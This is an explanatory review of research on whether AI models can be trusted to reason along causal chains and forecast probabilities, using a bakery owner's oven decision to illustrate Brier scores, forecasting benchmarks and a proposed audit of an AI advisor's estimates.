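### Evidence against a simple decay

Arbuzov and colleagues think the formula goes wrong by treating every token alike. Most tokens are easy to predict from the words just before them, and only a few commit the model to a fact or a conclusion. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, with error rate e, and the rest, with a much lower error rate f:

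P(correct) ≈ (1 − e)ᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is almost never right. If only 20 of those tokens matter, each with a 2% chance of error, and the others are safe, the answer is right 67% of the time. Making the answer longer does little harm unless it adds more tokens that matter.

Whether this ends the exponential decay depends on how k grows with n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k doubles when n does, and success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. They propose that k grows more slowly than n and may even stop growing, but their paper gathers other people's results and runs no experiments to test this. The paper is also about tokens, and a step of reasoning usually takes many tokens.

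The idea does suit the bakery story. An advisor could write three pages about it, but most of the reasoning depends on a few judgements, such as whether expensive flour would force the rival to close.

Islam and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models on chains of logical steps. They gave the models rules with made-up names, such as "if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2", stated that X0 was true, and asked whether the last item in the chain was true, false or indeterminate. Most models scored 100% or close to it at every length up to 64 steps, whereas a model with 99% accuracy per step would have got only 53% of the 64-step chains right. At 128 steps, the lowest score was 70%, and all seven models built to answer directly still scored 100%.

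These scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer was always "true". A model that wrote "true" without reading the rules would also have scored 100%. The same problem affects a second test, which added as many as 128 irrelevant rules.

In a third test, they added a statement that contradicted the middle of the chain, and counted "indeterminate" as correct. The seven direct-answer models got almost everything wrong, usually by answering "true". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The instructions didn't cover contradictions, and in classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so "true" was a defensible answer. Still, the third test helps us interpret the first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which got all 18 of its completed 128-step chains right, answered "indeterminate" in 72.5% of cases in the third test, so it wasn't just answering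 "true" by default. We can't tell whether the direct-answer models were.

Models that reason can probably follow long chains of simple, clearly stated rules without much difficulty. Sinha and colleagues' addition test is better evidence for this than the logic test, because a model can't get a running total right by always giving the same answer.

### Combining causal effects along a chain

Adding numbers and applying rules test whether a model can keep going. Advice also requires a model to combine causes, which Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, tested directly. They measured how much a cause matters by the probability that the effect would happen with the cause *and* would not happen without it. As long as the cause never prevents the effect, this equals

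P(effect if we bring about the cause) − P(effect if we prevent the cause)

Suppose an export restriction raises the chance of a jump in the price of flour from 5% to 50%, and a jump raises the chance that the rival closes from 6% to 30%. The two effects are 0.45 and 0.24. If the restriction can affect the rival only through the price of flour, and nothing else influences both, the effect of the restriction on the rival is their product:

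0.45 × 0.24 = 0.108

We can check this by directly calculating the rival's chance of closing. It is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 18% with the restriction and 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 7.2% without it. The difference is 10.8 percentage points, as before. A model that reasons consistently should give the same answer by either method. Maasch and colleagues prove that the multiplication also works in graphs with several parallel routes, provided that all the routes meet again at a single event before the next part begins.

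The researchers tested seven models with a puzzle about a party. Each guest is happy if they get enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy, so happiness spreads from one guest to the next. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about who would be happy, first in the original puzzle and then supposing a particular guest was happy regardless of the sweets. They calculated the causal effects from the answers.

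Only OpenAI's o1 got the effect of the first guest on the last one right, and only its answers were consistent across all the ways of splitting up the chain. After seeing two worked examples, GPT-4o gave answers about the separate parts that multiplied to the correct total, but its answers about the first and last guests did not match that total. For every model except o1, errors were larger when more guests stood between the cause and the effect. The experiment used one puzzle and models from 2024 or earlier, so it shows a kind of error to look for but doesn't measure how often current models make it.

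### What step counts mean for advice

A model that can add up 2,000 numbers should be able to multiply the five probabilities in the bakery story. But if the advisor misplaced a decimal point and reported 18%, the oven would seem to be worth 36,000 from the drought path alone, and the owner would make the mistake of buying it for 20,000.

A good record on long tasks gives her much less reason to trust the five probabilities themselves. Sinha and colleagues gave the models a dictionary containing every number they needed, and Islam and colleagues told the models to rely only on the rules they were given. An advisor has to come up with its own numbers and rules. It could score 100% on every test that supplies them and still be badly wrong when it gives the rival a 30% chance of closing.

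The number of reasoning steps also has little to do with the number of events in a causal chain. A model might use 200 steps to estimate the chance of one event by comparing what happened to bakeries in earlier price rises, which might improve the estimate. It can also list ten events in a single sentence.

Estimating a rival's chance of closing takes some judgement, and AI progress on judgement is harder to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical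 arguments. Models are easy to train on code and sums because programs can check the answers automatically. But the bakery owner may have to wait a year to learn whether her rival closes, and will then have only one result.

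## Model forecasts compared with what happened

To judge an AI system on more than one result, researchers collect its forecasts for hundreds of events, wait for the outcomes, and measure how far off the forecasts were.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For N forecasts, the formula is

Brier score = [(f1 − o1)² + ... + (fN − oN)²] / N

Each f is a forecast probability, and each o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose an AI advisor gives each of ten bakeries a 30% chance of closing within a year, and one closes. That bakery contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the other nine contribute 0.09 each, so the score is 1.30 / 10 = 0.13. If the advisor had given each bakery a 10% chance, it would have scored 0.09. Forecasting 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

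More generally, if a forecaster gives the same probability f to every event in a group, and a share p of the events happens, the score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second part is the penalty for a wrong probability, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the bakeries. The first part depends only on how often the events happen (their base rate), so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Someone who always answers with the base rate scores 0.09 if a tenth of the events happen and 0.25 if half of them do.

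Comparisons also depend on whether researchers report median or average scores. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concluded that paid experts were far ahead of language models, comparing the experts' median score of 0.0225 with an average of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3. A few bad misses affect a median much less than an average. The experts' average was 0.157, on about half of the questions.

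Finally, the forecasts should come before the outcomes. Some researchers use past questions and limit the model's search to older news, but the search can still return a page that reveals the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, mentions a system that scored 0.108 on past questions. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in only 1.65% of search results, but according to the review, such tests are still too weak to rule out leaked answers or luck.

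### Standings in late 2026

ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Lower scores are better. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 in October 2025, and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models had already overtaken the median forecast of the general public.

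By July 2026 the remaining gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Market questions often call for judgement about one-off events, while the generated questions favour a system that can look up many figures.

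"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the results don't rule out equal accuracy, even if the scores differ. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that in early July the superforecasters' median still had the best overall score, 69.3, and the company's own model was fourth with 67.7. According to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50 on this scale and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

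The human scores are also out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with models, but the institute also acknowledges the problem.

Another objection is that, for market questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August scored worse than the price itself, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, but it couldn't do this with a bakery owner's questions, which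 have no market price.

Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
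|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so performance depends a good deal on which systems make the forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places. The contest was still running, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

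Most of the leading systems are built for forecasting, and many search for news and combine several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems. So on a clear yes-or-no question, the bakery owner can reasonably trust a current chatbot's probability more than the guess of most people she could ask.

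### Forecasts written as scenes

Lu's study included a test in which a model made forecasts by writing fiction. The idea came from earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted award winners well when it wrote a story about a family watching the ceremony.

Lu gave 12 models 334 questions from Metaculus, along with summaries of news articles. In one version, the prompt asked directly for a probability. In the other, the model wrote a film script set just after the event would or wouldn't have happened, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the result and mention the probability their models had given it. These are the Brier scores for five of the models:

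| Model | Direct question | Film script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Writing a script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate, and Qwen3-235B was the exception. On another 130 questions, it made 10 of the 12 less accurate. The forecasts were sometimes underconfident. When writing scripts, two Claude models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

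Other differences between the two prompts, rather than the fiction itself, could have lowered accuracy. The direct prompt told the model to start from base rates, weigh the arguments on each side and check its answer. The script had to be under 150 words, and its experts were never wrong. A fairer test would give both versions the same instructions and the same room to reason. The script was also a conversation about a result, not a causal chain, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about stories like the one with the drought.

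### Asking for scenarios or base rates

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller changes in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They added short instructions to a plain request for a probability, and tried 37 such variations on four models from 2024, with 100 questions each. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how much six of the instructions changed the score. A minus sign means better forecasts.

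| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Explain how the event came about, then how it failed to (a premortem) | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it on the evidence | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

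In the main analysis, only the two harmful effects were statistically significant. A simpler analysis, which ignored that many answers shared a question or a model, also found significant benefits from base rates and from the 100 similar cases. It found no significant benefit from scenarios or premortems after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benefit from base rates, if real, is only about a twentieth of a typical score.

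The premortem is the closest of these to a causal story, because the model has to describe a chain of events that leads to the outcome. It hardly raised forecasts, although scenario exercises had done so with Tetlock's experts on Canada. The average forecast was 45% with the plain request, 47% with the premortem and 44% with the scenarios.

That is mildly reassuring, but a premortem also requires a second story, in which the event doesn't happen. An advisor that describes only the drought gives the owner no alternative to compare it with. The researchers also asked for only one probability per question, so they couldn't check whether the probabilities of competing outcomes would have added up to more than 100%.

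In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. Combining scenarios with a premortem changed the score by +0.004, which could easily be chance. Another prompt, written by superforecasters, asked the model to think of two or three related statements and estimate the probability of the event if each were true. It made forecasts significantly worse (+0.023). Asking for conditional probabilities therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, at least with models of that generation.

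### What added news does to a forecast

An AI advisor may also search the news before it answers, and real articles make its story look better supported. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasts with and without news on 500 ForecastBench questions. Only 15% of the events happened, but the model's average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five.

Those two averages seem to come from different questions, and events with more coverage may have been more likely to happen. Comparing forecasts on the same 500 questions with and without news search is safer.

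| Model | Average forecast without news | With news | Brier score without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 49% | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 42% | 48% | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, and the market prices scored 0.074. The news made both models slightly better at distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't, but it also raised their forecasts overall, which worsened their scores by more than the first effect improved them. An average forecast that is 34 points too high adds at least 0.34², or about 0.12, to the Brier score, almost half of Qwen's 0.250. When Lu and Zhang prompted Qwen to consider base rates and gave it fewer, more relevant articles, its average forecast fell to 39% and its score improved to 0.184.

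A plausible explanation is that reporters write about what might happen and rarely report that nothing happened. An owner who asks for news about wheat will find articles on droughts and export bans, but few on ordinary harvests.

The two models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That is tiny by current standards, so their results are a poor guide to how the strongest models would do. Cassi's system also retrieves recent news and filters it for relevance, and it forecasts about as well as superforecasters, so a system can use news and still forecast well. But its ranking doesn't show how it would have done without the news.

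### Conditional questions and events chosen by a model

Nearly all of these forecasts answer the question "Will this happen by that date?", but four of the five numbers in the bakery story are conditional probabilities. About a year before Alexander's article of November 2026, according to him, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. Alexander's account is second-hand, and a new test was under way when he wrote it.

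Conditional forecasts are slow to check because they can be tested only if their conditions come true. The 0.6 at the end of the bakery story applies only if the drought, the export restriction, the jump in price and the closure have all happened, which has a 3% chance by the advisor's own numbers. To test 50 final links like this one, researchers would need about 1,700 such stories.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. It could be right only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to separate causation from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real election or wheat harvest.

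An advisor also chooses which events to write about, whereas ForecastBench gives models the questions. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) had a model write 150 possible events on 15 topics in February 2024, and checked in October which had happened. On 72 of them, their company's system scored 0.186 and plain GPT-4o scored 0.236. Both used GPT-4o, which came out in May, so the probabilities must have been produced after the events were written, and some answers could have leaked. The test also covered single events, not the chains that might connect them.

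Checking whole stories would take many events with known outcomes, but AI can now do much of the work of collecting them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-searching AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later.

### From single questions to a whole path

A forecaster can score well on single questions without knowing anything about how events depend on one another, but the probability of a path depends on those relationships. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance. They might always happen together, or one might happen exactly when the other doesn't. A forecaster who gives each event 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 in both cases, but the chance that both events happen is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

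Errors that hardly affect a Brier score can also greatly distort a product of probabilities. An advisor that overestimates every probability by ten percentage points worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.1² = 0.01, half the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. But the same error at every step raises the estimated probability of the bakery's drought path from 1.8% to 5.0%, as calculated earlier, so the path seems to be worth 10,000 to the owner instead of 3,600.

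Scoring the whole path as a single yes-or-no question would barely reveal the mistake, because the penalty for answering 5.0% when the true chance is 1.8% is about 0.001. The mistake is easier to see by counting how often such stories come true. If 1,000 stories each have a 1.8% chance, about 18 should come true, but an advisor that gave each one 5% would have predicted 50.

The questions in these tests also tend to cover a shorter period than a long story does. In Lu's study, the average time from forecast to answer was 38 days, but a drought could take a year or more to close a bakery.

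Accuracy also varies by subject, and an average over many subjects can hide poor accuracy in one of them. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

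## How to check a causal story from an AI

Suppose the advisor ends the drought story by telling the bakery owner that there is a 40% chance the rival's customers will come over. The oven would then be worth 0.4 × 200,000 = 80,000, four times its price. The owner can check the 40% estimate in an evening with the advisor itself, a calculator and some local records. Researchers have studied several steps of the audit below, but the audit as a whole is an untested proposal.

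### Rewriting the events as questions

Some of the story's events are too vague to have a probability. "The exporter restricts sales" could mean a total ban or a few weeks of extra paperwork. The owner should turn each event into a yes-or-no question with a deadline, precise enough that two people who looked up the facts separately would give the same answer.

| In the story | As a question |
|---|---|
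| Drought cuts the exporter's harvest | Will the country's official wheat harvest for 2027 be at least 15% below its average for the previous five years? |
| Exporter restricts sales | Will its government bring a ban, quota or new tax on wheat exports into force by 31 December 2027? |
| Flour rises by half | Will the owner's supplier charge at least 50% more per sack than today at any time before 31 March 2028? |
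| Rival bakery closes | Will the rival's shop stay shut for 30 days in a row before 30 September 2028? |
| Its customers come over | Will the owner's orders exceed what one oven can bake on at least 20 days of any month before 31 December 2028? |

The questions don't have to match the story exactly. The harvest question no longer mentions drought, so a bad frost would count too. But the owner should keep the wording fixed once she has chosen it, because small differences can change the answer.

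In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write short-term questions that bear on a longer-term one. Another model could settle 86% to 95% of these questions. But questions that looked alike often had different answers. Among closely similar pairs in which both questions included a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds and 24% ended with one yes and one no.

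One of the longer-term questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's shorter-term question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest *and* charge one. The police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the price on a prediction market about the jewels moved sharply. The charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the news.

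If the advisor makes a claim about the past, such as what would have happened if the owner had bought the oven last year, she can't test it by setting a deadline. She has to judge the argument itself, and Tetlock and Belkin's criteria for counterfactuals are a better guide for that.

### Asking for the numbers

The owner should ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. Each question should state all the earlier events as facts and leave out the later ones. For the price of flour, she could write:

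*Suppose this country's 2027 wheat harvest was at least 15% below average, and its government then restricted wheat exports. How likely is it that my flour will cost at least 50% more than today before 31 March 2028?*

She shouldn't mention the oven or her hopes for it. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions, and a remark that the person asking felt "really optimistic" was among the most damaging.

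Say the advisor gives the same five probabilities as before, so the path again comes to 1.8%. The owner can then test whether a link exists at all by asking how likely the rival is to close if the price of flour does *not* rise by half. The advisor put the chance of closure after the rise at 30%. An answer of 8% would mean the advisor thinks the price matters a good deal. An answer of 28% would mean it thinks the price makes almost no difference, and so the story links two barely related events.

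She then asks how likely the outcome is, mentioning only the two bakeries and the deadline and leaving out the wheat and droughts. Suppose the answer is 6%.

### Where a 40% chance could come from

The 40% and the 1.8% could both be right, but only if other ways the customers might come over account for the remaining 38.2 percentage points. The 40% and the 6% contradict each other because they are different answers to the same question.

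To see which is more believable, the owner can list what might cause her rival to close. She should count each closure once, under its main cause, and include a line for causes she hasn't thought of.

| Main cause of the rival's closing | Chance |
|---|---|
| Drought, export restriction and dearer flour | 3% |
| The owner retires or sells up | 3% |
| The lease ends | 2% |
| Anything else | 2% |
| Total | 10% |

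If the rival has a 10% chance of closing, and there is a 60% chance of gaining the customers after a closure, the chance of both is 6%. For the chance of gaining the customers to reach 40% through closures alone, the rival would need a 67% chance of closing. If the chance of closing is 10%, the customers would need a 38% chance of coming over while the rival is still open. The advisor's story gives no reason to believe either the 67% or the 38%.

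Software can produce longer lists. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that finds every result it can reach from a given situation within a set number of events. Given the relations among six countries in January 2021 and a limit of five events, it produced eight scenarios. Each of the three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years appears at the end of one scenario. The researchers wrote the program's rules after the wars had begun, so this is weak evidence that it can forecast wars. The program also doesn't give probabilities, and the paper notes that a plausible scenario need not be likely.

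A list of routes can raise the owner's estimates just because she has pictured each one, as scenario exercises did with Tetlock's experts. Comparing the total with a base rate helps to limit this effect. Suppose local records show that 4 of the county's 40 bakeries closed in the past two years, which is 10%, the same as the total from her list. With so few bakeries, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, but even 24% would put the outcome at only 14%, far below 40%. Records of 400 bakeries with 40 closures would narrow the range to about 7% to 13%.

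The owner could instead paste all the figures into one conversation and ask the advisor to reconcile them. The advisor might lower the 40% to 6%, or it might keep the 40% and raise the other routes from 4.2% to 38.2%. Both sets of numbers obey the rules of probability, but they lead to opposite decisions about the oven. Separate conversations are therefore good for finding contradictions. Asking about everything together removed nearly all contradictions in Andrews and Sarkar's study, but that doesn't necessarily make the answers accurate. Jhang asked for the probabilities of three options together and scaled them to total 100%, which improved one measure of error but brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

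### Ways the chain could break

The owner should also ask what could stop the chain of events partway. Another exporter might have a record harvest, the rival might have fixed its flour price in advance, or a supermarket might take the rival's customers.

She may have to ask for possible interruptions directly, because language models have been poor at following interrupted chains. Xiong and colleagues wrote some *Com²* questions in which a sudden event interrupts the usual course of events, then asked for the long-term result. The 16 models chose the answer counted as correct only 24% to 34% of the time. Those models are now old, and nobody has shown that asking for possible interruptions makes a forecast better.

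The conditional probabilities should already allow for interruptions, since a 30% chance that the rival closes leaves a 70% chance that something saves it. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 1.8% by a further probability for each interruption. An interruption matters when the owner knows something the advisor didn't. If she knows that her rival has a fixed-price contract, she might cut that 30% to 5%. The probability of the path then falls to 0.3%, but the probability of the outcome falls only from 6% to 4.5%, because it can happen in other ways.

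### Which estimate would change the decision

At a price of 20,000, the oven is worth buying if the outcome is at least 10% likely. The owner can change one estimate at a time and see how far it must move for the outcome's probability to reach 10%. To keep the sums simple, we can assume the rival has the same 7.8% chance of closing unless the drought, the restriction and the jump in flour prices all happen.

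| Estimate | Now | Needed to justify the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Customers come over while the rival is still open | 0% | 4.4% |
| Rival closes for any reason | 10% | 16.7% |
| Customers come over if the rival closes | 60% | 100% |
| Rival closes after the whole chain up to dearer flour | 30% | 97% |
| Drought, restriction or jump in price, each changed alone | 50%, 40%, 50% | Even 100% is too low |

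The story leaves out the most important estimate, which is the chance that enough customers would switch while the rival is open. The calculations so far have assumed that none would, but a 4.4% chance would justify the oven. The owner would learn more by asking ten of the rival's customers what they think of its bread than by reading about wheat.

She can also wait to buy the oven. If the drought and the export restriction both happen, the chance of the outcome rises to 11.3% and the oven is worth about 22,700, slightly more than it costs. If the rival closes, the chance rises to 60% and the oven is worth 120,000. A shop that can get an oven installed within a few weeks has little reason to buy one two years early, unless the rival's customers would settle somewhere else in the meantime.

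Dai and colleagues use a standard formula for how much the answer to a question is likely to tell us about an outcome:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p1) + (1 − q) × H(p0)]

Here p is the outcome's probability now, q is the chance that the answer is yes, and p1 and p0 are the outcome's probabilities after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for a certainty:

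H(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

For the question "Will the rival close?", q is 0.10, p1 is 0.6 and p0 is 0, so the value is 0.23 bits. For "Will there be a drought?", q is 0.5, p1 is 0.073 and p0 is 0.047, so the value is only 0.002 bits.

The formula measures uncertainty, not money. The owner wouldn't buy the oven at 7.3% or at 4.7%, so a perfect forecast of the drought is worth nothing to her for this decision. A perfect forecast of the closure is worth 0.10 × (120,000 − 20,000) = 10,000, because she would buy the oven only if it would be profitable.

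### Whether models can name what matters

An owner without a spreadsheet might ask the advisor which question she should look into. People who study arguments call such a question a crux, meaning that its answer would change the conclusion. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that models are not yet very good at finding cruxes.

Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, they gave a model up to ten news articles and asked it for a crux that would be settled within a particular 30-day period. They compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux was settled with its average price in the 24 hours after. Bigger moves scored higher, and the average score estimates the value of information in bits.

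Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment picked in hindsight. For a market starting at 50%, those scores would correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 also beat the random moment, but the other five models did not do so reliably.

The hindsight score is an unfair target, because some big moves come from surprises or noise that nobody could have predicted. Other news may also have moved the price on the same day. Scores rose with the models' general ability (correlation 0.90), so the strongest models of late 2026, which the study did not include, may do better. Learning the answers to Claude's cruxes also improved three other models' average Brier score on the original questions from 0.198 to 0.176.

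*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will disagree about. It used 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts of each, and 15 questions from Metaculus. A model first listed the facts on which it expected the forecasts to differ. The finished forecasts were then compared in pairs to record where they actually differed.

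One predicted crux for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would decide it, but the forecasts actually disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To measure the match, the researchers pooled both lists and grouped cruxes about the same thing. For the basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9% with shuffled labels. Both results were below chance, which means the two lists tended to cover different subjects. On Metaculus, the forecasts had used web searches that the predicting model never saw, which could explain part of the mismatch. But the mismatch also appeared in the basketball test, where the model had read every report the forecasts relied on.

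Reading one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but still missed many of the disagreements, or cruxes. For a basketball game, the number of distinct cruxes grew from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine. The study used small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano. It gave every crux equal weight, so the missed ones may have been unimportant. It also did not test whether a list of cruxes helps a person decide.

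For the oven, the owner could ask for the whole forecast in five new conversations, then compare the reasons as well as the percentages. If two of the five assume that the rival rents its shop and the others assume that it owns the building, she can check which is true. Comparing forecasts won't reveal a wrong assumption that all five share. If they all assume that customers stay with a bakery until it closes, for example, she will miss the estimate that matters most.

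### Asking for several estimates

The average of several estimates from the same person can be more accurate than a single estimate. Jhang tried this with a model by asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. When asked about Tomasz, the birdwatcher who might drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%. The weighted average was 1.9%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for one number.

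The method did not reliably reduce bias in Jhang's other experiments. One of them tested whether a random number in the question pulled the answer towards it. Asking for five estimates reduced this effect from 0.95 to 0.34 on Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 on gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the answers moved in full proportion to the number.

In another experiment, the models learned that something had happened and then estimated how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's error grew by 10.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's shrank by 4.2. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was the only effect, across the 45 statistical tests Jhang planned in advance, that was clearly larger than the study's minimum for a meaningful effect.

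A follow-up experiment helps explain the harm. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by about 2 to 4 percentage points. But when Jhang averaged the same five estimates with and without their weights, the results differed by less than a tenth of a point. The added error therefore seems to come mostly from the request changing the estimates themselves. The five estimates are also not independent, because the model writes them in a single answer, where they can affect each other.

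The order in which a model gives its answer may matter too. In a small pilot with GPT-4o-mini, the average error on probability problems was 10.9 points when the model gave a single estimate and 19.3 when it gave five. The error was 7.3 points when the model committed to one number before listing five others in ascending order, and 6.4 when it worked through the starting probability and the evidence step by step. Each figure comes from only four problems, which included all the numbers the model needed. In real forecasting, Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasts got worse when they told models to start from a prior probability and update it. A model that has to invent its starting probability can do the arithmetic correctly and still give an estimate that is far off.

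### An added-event test for evaluators

People who evaluate AI advisors need a check that works on thousands of stories. They could add events to a story and see whether the probability the AI gives it ever rises. Paleka and colleagues tested similar rules on up to three events, but using this check on long stories that a model writes itself is an untested proposal.

The evaluator first has the model write a story and splits it into dated events. A program then asks for the joint probability of the first event alone, of the first two together, and so on up to the whole path. It asks each question in a separate conversation and in random order. It also asks for the probability of each event given all the earlier ones. The bakery story might give these invented results:

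| Events included | Stated joint probability | Product of the conditional probabilities | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 20% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 8% | 3% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 9% | 1.8% | 2.32 |

The violation rate is the share of added events that made the stated probability go up:

violation rate = number of rises / number of added events

Here the probability rose once, from 8% to 9%, in four additions, so the rate is 25%. The other measure compares the stated joint probability with the product of the model's own conditional probabilities:

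log ratio = log₂(stated joint probability / product of conditional probabilities)

A log ratio of 0 means the two figures agree, and each increase of 1 doubles the stated figure relative to the other. The final 2.32 means 9% is five times 1.8%. Logarithms treat overestimates and underestimates equally. If one story's stated probability is five times too high and another's is five times too low, the plain ratios average 2.6, which looks like overestimation, while the log ratios average 0. Evaluators should also report the average size of the log ratios, ignoring sign, so that large errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

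Both measures are necessary because a model could pass one and fail the other. A model that answered 5% to everything would have a violation rate of 0, but its log ratio for the first two events would be 4.3, because 5% is twenty times 5% × 5%. A model could also have small log ratios but a violation rate above 0, if its stated probability rose slightly when an almost certain event was added to the chain.

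A model may also give a higher probability by chance after an event is added to the story. Suppose its answers vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the added event should lower the probability from 20% to 19%, the model will give a higher number about 36% of the time. If the event should lower it to 10%, a rise will almost never happen. Evaluators should ask some questions twice in different words to measure this variation, and count only rises that exceed it.

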